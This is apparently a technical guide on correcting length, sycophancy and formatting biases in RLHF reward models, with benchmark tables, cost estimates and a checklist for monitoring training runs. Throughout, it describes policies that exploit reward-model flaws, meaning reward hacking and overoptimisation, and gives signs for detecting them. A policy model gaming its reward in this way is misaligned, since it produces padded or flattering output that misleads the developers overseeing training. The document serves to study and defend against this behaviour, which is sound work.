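The experiments used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. They trained the policies with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. The first two columns give AlpacaEval win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the last gives win rates for summaries by a smaller policy.

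| Reward | LC win rate | Plain win rate | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.9% | 22.6% | 42.3% |
| Fixed reward model | 28.4% | 30.2% | 75.3% |
| Updating only the output layer | 31.0% | 31.8% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 38.2% | 81.6% |

Training with R2M raised both win rates on AlpacaEval and produced slightly shorter answers than training with the fixed reward model. The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the policy's activations with random noise, so the activations must contain useful information. Updating only the output layer helped on AlpacaEval but lowered the summarization result by more than eight points, so this simpler version is risky.

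The weakness of both versions is that the reward model supplies its own labels. If it gives a padded response the highest score in a group, the next update treats that response as preferred and strengthens the error. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, which were labeled by AI, the accuracy of R2M with Llama rose from 69.2% before training to 78.6% after it, compared with 72.3% for the fixed reward model. This suggests that such errors did not dominate here, although the AI labels may share some of the reward model's biases. The researchers also didn't start from a reward model with a known bias. Developers who do should add some pairs labeled by people or from an answer key to each update.

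R2M's policies moved further from the starting policy and earned higher rewards. They also had better win rates, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that the policies avoided overoptimisation. A stricter test would compare the methods at the same KL divergence and continue training until quality falls.

### Monitoring a training run

Developers can apply these findings by tracking quality separately from reward throughout the run.

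1. Set aside about 200 prompts and choose a measure of quality that does not use the corrected reward model. An answer key or human comparisons are best. A reward model from a different pretraining run is a cheaper substitute, but it may share some of the same errors.
2. Before training, run best-of-n with n = 4, 16 and 64. If measured quality falls as n grows, fix the correction first. Passing this test isn't enough, because best-of-64 reaches a KL divergence of at most about 3.2, and reinforcement learning can go much further.
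3. Train one policy on the corrected scores and another on the uncorrected scores, and compare them at equal KL divergence. Otherwise a difference in the size of the rewards can look like an effect of the correction.
4. At regular intervals of KL divergence, have the policy answer the reserved prompts. Record the corrected score, measured quality, length and other attributes, along with the spread of scores among several responses to the same prompt.
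5. At each check, have people label some of the highest-scoring responses and some of an unusual kind that has become more common. Random samples alone can miss a rare error until the policy has learned to exploit it.
6. Save every checkpoint, and keep the one with the best measured quality, not the one with the highest reward.

The thresholds in the table are starting points that developers should adapt to the noise in their own measurements.

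| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The score rises while measured quality falls at two checks in a row | Overoptimisation | Stop and return to the best checkpoint |
| More than a tenth of responses lie outside the range of lengths used to fit the correction | The correction is extrapolating | Pause and refit on recent responses |
| The score again rises with the corrected attribute when the content stays the same | The correction is stale | Pause and refit |
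| An uncorrected attribute, such as exclamation marks or agreement with the user, keeps increasing | The policy is exploiting another bias | Stop and test that attribute with rewritten responses |
| Responses to the same prompt get nearly equal scores, but people still see clear differences | The reward no longer separates good responses from bad ones | Stop and label new pairs from the current policy |

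A single check on 200 prompts can't detect a small decline, because the win rate is uncertain by about seven points either way. Using the same prompts at every check removes some of this noise, and comparing each checkpoint directly with the best earlier one makes a decline easier to detect. Invented measurements in medical notes are serious enough to justify stopping training after one confirmed increase in them, even if average quality is still rising.

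## Choosing between a correction and retraining

A developer can usually fit a correction to a faulty reward model within a day. The computing needed to retrain a model with eight billion parameters costs very little, so the choice depends more on whether the developer has suitable labels, access to the weights, and the resources to test the result.

### Five kinds of cost

| Method | Labels | Fitting | Added cost per scored response | What to test again | Access needed |
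|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature or affine map | A few hundred | Seconds | None | Uses that depend on the size of scores | Scores |
| Length regression | None, or a few hundred to set its strength | Seconds | Almost none | Pairs that differ in length | Scores and text |
| SAE edit | None | One pass over about 1,000 texts | 7% to 13% of a scoring pass for each edited layer | All kinds of prompt | Weights and a matching SAE |
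| New output layer | Probably thousands | Minutes, once the features are saved | None | All kinds of prompt | Weights |
| Average of several models | None | Almost none | A full scoring pass for each extra model | All kinds of prompt | Scores from each model |
| Retraining | Tens of thousands | A few GPU-hours | None | All kinds of prompt, and every setting tuned to the old scores | Weights and GPUs with enough memory for training |

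Some corrections need less retesting than retraining does because they leave most comparisons unchanged. A length regression doesn't change the margin between equally long responses, so developers can concentrate on pairs that differ in length. Retraining changes every margin. It also changes the spread of the scores and the arbitrary constant for each prompt, so developers have to choose β and any cut-off for filtering data again, and redo any correction fitted to the old model.

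### A worked budget

Training a reward model takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to compute the score and four to compute the gradients. If each response is 500 tokens long, prompt included, training a model with eight billion weights on 80,000 pairs (80 million tokens) takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Scoring takes only the first two operations per weight and token, so scoring 300,000 responses (150 million tokens) with the same model takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

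The table assumes that a GPU sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, and that each human comparison costs $1. Expert labels can cost far more.

| Item | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the reward model on 80,000 pairs | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 5.3 | $11 |
| Score 300,000 responses | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 | $7 |
| Fit the length regression to those scores | | None | Under 1 cent |
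| Train one policy of the same size by DPO on 60,000 pairs | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 5.3 | $11 |
| Compare policies on 200 prompts at six checkpoints | | | $1,200 |
| Collect 80,000 new preference labels | | | $80,000 |

These estimates are realistic. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports training an eight-billion-parameter reward model in 50 minutes on eight GPUs, or 6.7 GPU-hours. The regression figure assumes the 30 seconds of processor time that Huang and colleagues reported.

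Developers who plan to label DPO pairs need the 300,000 scores anyway, so the regression adds only 30 seconds. Retraining the reward model and scoring everything again costs about $18 in total. Either way, they should train at least one policy to test the result, which takes as much computing as retraining the reward model.

A correction therefore saves mostly on labels, testing and access. Even the labels may be free if a public preference dataset suits the task and doesn't introduce the same bias. Hardware can still be an obstacle. Full training of this model used roughly 55 to 57 GB of memory on each of the eight GPUs, whereas scoring needs about 16 GB for the weights and fits on one. A model with 70 billion parameters needs almost nine times as many operations and almost nine times as much memory.

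### The running cost of an SAE edit

Some corrections take little computation to fit but add computation every time the reward model scores a response. The clearest example is SteerRM, Sun and colleagues' method for switching off formatting units. It uses the larger of the two dictionary sizes that Llama Scope published.

With 4,096 activations and 131,072 units, the SAE's encoder and decoder have 537 million weights each. At two operations per weight, running both takes 2.1 billion operations per token, compared with 16 billion for the reward model itself. The ten units that SteerRM switches off can be spread over one to ten layers, and each edited layer needs its own SAE.

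| Layers edited | Extra operations, full decoder | Extra operations, decoder limited to active units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 7% |
| 4 | 54% | 27% |
| 10 | 134% | 67% |

The last column is lower because only about 34 to 50 units are active at once in these layers, and the decoder can skip the others. The encoder still has to compute every unit to find out which are active.

After about 900,000 responses, an edit with four layers and a full decoder has used as many operations as retraining would. A developer who labels one dataset will never reach that number, but several online training runs might. Each SAE also takes up 2.1 GB of memory in a 16-bit format, so ten of them take up more than the reward model.

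Developers can avoid nearly all of this by computing only the ten selected units and subtracting their vectors from the original activations. Llama Scope trained its SAEs with a Top-K rule, under which a unit is active only if it is among the strongest, so the shortcut needs a fixed threshold for each unit instead. Developers should check that the edited scores still behave as expected.

### Changing the features

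Retraining can add information to a model's features that would be unavailable to any correction of the frozen model. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches directly in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. Starting from the small language model Gemma 2B, they trained either a nonlinear output network on frozen features or the whole model. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on HHH-Alignment, a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

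| Training pairs | Held-out pairs, frozen | Held-out pairs, retrained | HHH, frozen | HHH, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 63.9% | 68.8% | 68.6% | 70.3% |
| 400,000 | 63.8% | 72.1% | 66.4% | 73.4% |

The retrained version kept improving with more labels, but the frozen version did no better with ten times as many, which suggests that its features were limiting it. Those features came from a general language model. In the earlier experiments with *RewardUQ*, small output layers did much better on the features of a model already trained on preferences, so the gap between the frozen and retrained versions would probably be smaller for someone who already has a reward model.

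How developers retrain also matters. A new output layer starts with random weights, so the gradients it sends back can damage useful features. Yang and colleagues reduced this damage by keeping the language model's original text output layer and training it alongside the reward, so the features had to stay useful for generating text. With 400,000 pairs, this raised accuracy from 73.4% to 79.8% on HHH-Alignment, but only from 72.1% to 73.2% on the held-out pairs. This method produced the GRM reward models used in many of the correction experiments.

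### Removing a known bias during training

Two recent methods retrain the backbone so that its scores depend less on length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduces one of them, FiMi-RM, which first learns how the bias varies with length.

1. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training produces a reward model with its length bias intact.
2. A small network receives nothing but the length of a response, encoded as 32 numbers, and predicts the score. Training maximises the correlation between its predictions and the real scores.
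3. The reward model then trains on the Bradley-Terry loss plus the absolute correlation between its scores and those predictions.
4. In the third stage the two networks take turns, eight steps each, so the small network keeps up as the bias changes shape.

The fitted curves rose steeply for short responses and flattened for longer ones, and some fell slightly at the end. The regression of Huang and colleagues can follow the same curve because it fits a separate line around each length, although Zhao and colleagues include it among the straight-line methods over which they claim an advantage. FiMi-RM differs from that regression because its backbone continues to learn from preference labels and can adjust to the removal of the shortcut.

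The experiments used 30,000 pairs to train reward models based on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. Accuracy fell on test pairs in which the longer response was better, rose on the others, and declined slightly overall. Some loss is to be expected when a model stops favoring longer responses, because the longer response was better in 58% of the pairs. Zhao and colleagues also report higher length-controlled win rates and shorter answers with both best-of-8 and DPO.

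Li and colleagues' method, called DIR, applies to any attribute that someone can label automatically. During training, a small classifier looks at the difference between the features of the two responses and tries to tell, for instance, whether the preferred one is longer. The backbone pays a penalty if the classifier succeeds:

average over pairs i of [log q(b_i | Δ_i) − average over j of log q(b_j | Δ_i)]

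Here Δ_i is the feature difference for pair i, b_i is its label ("longer" or "shorter"), and q is the classifier's probability. If the features contain no information about length, the classifier gives every pair the same probabilities and the penalty is zero on average. The paper prints this term with the opposite sign, and minimising it as printed would strengthen the bias, so anyone implementing it should check the sign. Training took 67 minutes with DIR, compared with 50 for the ordinary method.

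The most informative test combined two biases. Li and colleagues put "Yes, you are right." before one of the responses in 40% of the training examples, choosing the preferred one 70% of the time. They then trained three models and measured their accuracy on RM-Bench.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 72.8% | 39.9% | 67.3% |
| DIR for length | 88.7% | 72.4% | 44.3% | 68.4% |
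| DIR for length and sycophancy | 88.0% | 75.1% | 46.9% | 70.0% |

In the last row, accuracy rose even on Normal pairs, where SteerRM had caused small losses in every Llama model. With the phrase in 80% of the examples, both versions of DIR raised Normal accuracy by about two points. This is some evidence that retraining can improve how well a reward model judges content as well as remove a shortcut, although each figure comes from a single run on deliberately damaged data.

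A stronger penalty brings back the trade-off between Hard and Easy accuracy. On a different training set, raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 10 increased Hard accuracy from 47.9% to 64.4% but reduced Easy accuracy from 88.9% to 74.9%, and overall accuracy rose by less than a point. Penalising two biases at once weakened the effect on each. On answers where the flattering phrase came before the worse response, accuracy was 82.6% with ordinary training, 88.6% with DIR for sycophancy alone and 84.4% with DIR for both biases.

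### Finding a bias that nobody has named

With FiMi-RM and DIR, as with nearly all post-hoc corrections, the user must know which bias to remove. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to find candidate biases. The language model reads a prompt with two responses and describes what the reward model rewarded in the higher-scoring one.

To test a description, another language model adds the described behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The description passes if the first score rises and the second falls. DPO then trains the explainer to prefer descriptions that pass. For FsfairX, 48.4% of the best explainer's descriptions passed, against 35.6% of GPT-4o's. More than half of the best explainer's descriptions failed, so developers should test any description with these two edits before acting on it.

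On 50 response pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, the procedure found six suspicious preferences: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details, mentioning extra applications, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. Someone still has to decide which of these are errors. For example, "roughly 80 to 90% confident" is useful when the answer has a basis for the number, so rewarding it is an error only when the number is invented.

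He and colleagues then built training pairs by leaving the better response unchanged and adding one of these behaviours to the worse one. As a control, they trained the same reward models on an equal number of general preference pairs. RewardHackBench tests resistance to such tricks, and JudgeBench tests general ability.

| Reward model | RewardHackBench: before | General pairs | Targeted pairs | JudgeBench: before | General pairs | Targeted pairs |
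|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 58.6 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 63.5 | 61.6 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 70.7 | 71.5 | 70.3 |

General pairs alone produced 60% to 71% of the gain on RewardHackBench, so much of the benefit came from further training on good data. The newest model, which started highest, gained about a point either way. The targeted pairs mattered more on a second bias benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, where FsfairX rose from 62.6 to 65.1 with general pairs and to 70.4 with targeted ones.

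The targeted pairs add the suspicious behaviour only to worse responses, so a model can also fit them by learning to penalise polished or assertive answers. Adding the behaviour to some of the better responses would prevent this.

Searching for biases requires only scores, so developers can do it even when they can't retrain the reward model. For example, they could find a preference for repeated details and then remove it with a projection or a regression.

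### The comparison that is missing

The papers that introduced these three retraining methods do not compare them with the length regression or an activation edit on the same reward model, and Sun and colleagues did not compare SteerRM with a retrained model. The only post-hoc baseline that Zhao and colleagues or Li and colleagues tested is a fixed length penalty, the crudest of the corrections.

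Li and colleagues used that penalty in PPO with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The resulting policy averaged 61.4% on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 63.3% for a policy trained on the scores of an open Skywork reward model and 66.2% for DIR. DIR beat the penalty on eight of the nine tests. But three tests account for nearly 90% of DIR's lead over the Skywork policy, and on one of them, a reading test, scores ranged from 54% to 79% across policies trained from the same initial model. Differences in how the policies format their answers could easily cause a gap that large.

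A fair experiment would start from one trained reward model and one set of labels. It would compare the length regression, a new output layer, LoRA and full retraining at several numbers of labels, and train a policy with each. On the budget above, the GPU time would cost a few hundred dollars.

### An order of decisions

Until someone runs that experiment, the sensible approach that takes the fewest resources is to try a correction, with a fixed limit on how long to keep trying. The numbers below are judgment calls, and developers should choose their own before seeing any results.

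1. Have experts recheck 100 to 200 labels. If the mistakes lean one way, replace those labels first, because retraining and refitting would both learn the same mistake.
2. Write down how the scores will be used. If only their scale is wrong and the use is best-of-n or DPO labelling, stop here.
3. Check access. Without the weights, the choices are a correction to the scores, a second reward model, or a new model of one's own.
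4. Run the diagnostic tests for the type of error. If the features lack the distinction, skip to step 7.
5. Fit the weakest correction that could work, and measure accuracy separately on pairs where the bias helps the better response, where it hurts it, and where it cancels.
6. Keep the correction if it closes at least half of the gap between the first two groups and costs no more than one point on the third. Allow one second attempt with a different method.
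7. Otherwise, look for an outside signal such as an answer key. If there is none, retrain, beginning with a small pilot.
8. Test whatever survives in best-of-n and then in a short policy run, against the uncorrected model.

Even when a correction passes, retraining may later become the better choice. It is worth reconsidering when developers are adding a third correction to the same model, when the correction becomes outdated within a single training run, or when an SAE edit has processed more responses than the break-even number.

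### A length-biased model behind an API

Suppose a company rents a reward model through an API and has used it to score five responses to each of 60,000 prompts. Its developers use a language model to pad 200 answers without adding content, and the scores rise for 160 of them. The developers don't have access to the reward model's weights, so they can't edit them, give the model a new output layer or retrain it.

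They fit the length regression after subtracting each prompt's average score and length. This gives a curve B. Some of the length effect may be real quality, so they collect 300 human comparisons and fit

p = sigmoid(a · (r1 − r2) − k · (B1 − B2))

and then subtract k/a times the curve. Half of the comparisons should be random pairs. The other half should be pairs that change order when the whole curve is subtracted, since those are the ones the decision affects.

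Suppose the fit gives a = 1.5 and k = 0.9, so k/a = 0.6. A long response scores 0.5 points higher than a short one, and the curve attributes 0.7 points to length. Subtracting all 0.7 would put the short response ahead by 0.2, while subtracting 60% of it leaves the long one ahead by 0.08. With so few labels the ratio is uncertain, and if its confidence interval runs from 0 to 1, the developers need more labels.

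People prefer the short response in 60% of the 150 pairs that change order, with a margin of error of about eight points. That is enough to justify a correction. The total cost is $300, and the work takes an afternoon.

The provider could still replace the model without notice. To detect this, the developers can save 200 responses, score them again every week, and refit the curve if the scores change. If the correction had failed, they could have trained their own reward model on public pairs for about $11 of GPU time, but most of the work would have been showing that the new model was better than the rented one.

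### A model that cannot tell correct proofs from incorrect ones

Suppose a team has the weights of an eight-billion-parameter reward model and wants to train a policy to write mathematical proofs. On 1,000 pairs of proofs that differ in a single faulty step, the model prefers the correct proof 52% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Linear and small nonlinear probes trained on 4,000 labelled pairs reach 53%. As a check on the method, the same kind of probe identifies the topic of the proof with 95% accuracy.

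If a reward model can't tell valid proof steps from invalid ones, a correction for scale, length or style can't teach it to. The nearest published evidence comes from the mathematics section of RM-Bench, where SteerRM changed accuracy by an average of 0.3 points and the six models stayed between 59% and 65%. Retraining with DIR for length and sycophancy added only about one point. So retraining helps with proofs only if the new pairs teach the model to tell valid steps from invalid ones.

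A post-hoc correction that uses an outside signal is worth trying before retraining. If the policy writes its proofs in a formal language, a proof assistant such as Lean can check each one. When scores for the same prompt never differ by more than 4, adding 5 to the score of every proof that passes ranks all verified proofs above the rest, and the reward model's original scores still rank the verified proofs by clarity. The backbone stays frozen throughout.

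For proofs in ordinary language, the team needs to retrain. It can take correct proofs, have a language model introduce one error into each, and ask mathematicians to confirm the errors in a sample. Each correct proof and its flawed version form a training pair. A pilot with LoRA on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 pairs shows whether accuracy rises with more data. Even with proofs of 1,000 tokens, the largest run takes about half a GPU-hour, so nearly all the cost is the mathematicians' time.

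The test pairs should contain mistakes that students or other language models made naturally, because a reward model can learn to recognise how one language model inserts errors. If accuracy on those pairs climbs from 52% to 57% and then 63%, more data should help. If it stays flat at 4,000 pairs, a backbone of this size may be unable to check a proof in a single pass, and the team should try a stronger backbone or a generative reward model that works through the steps before judging the proof.
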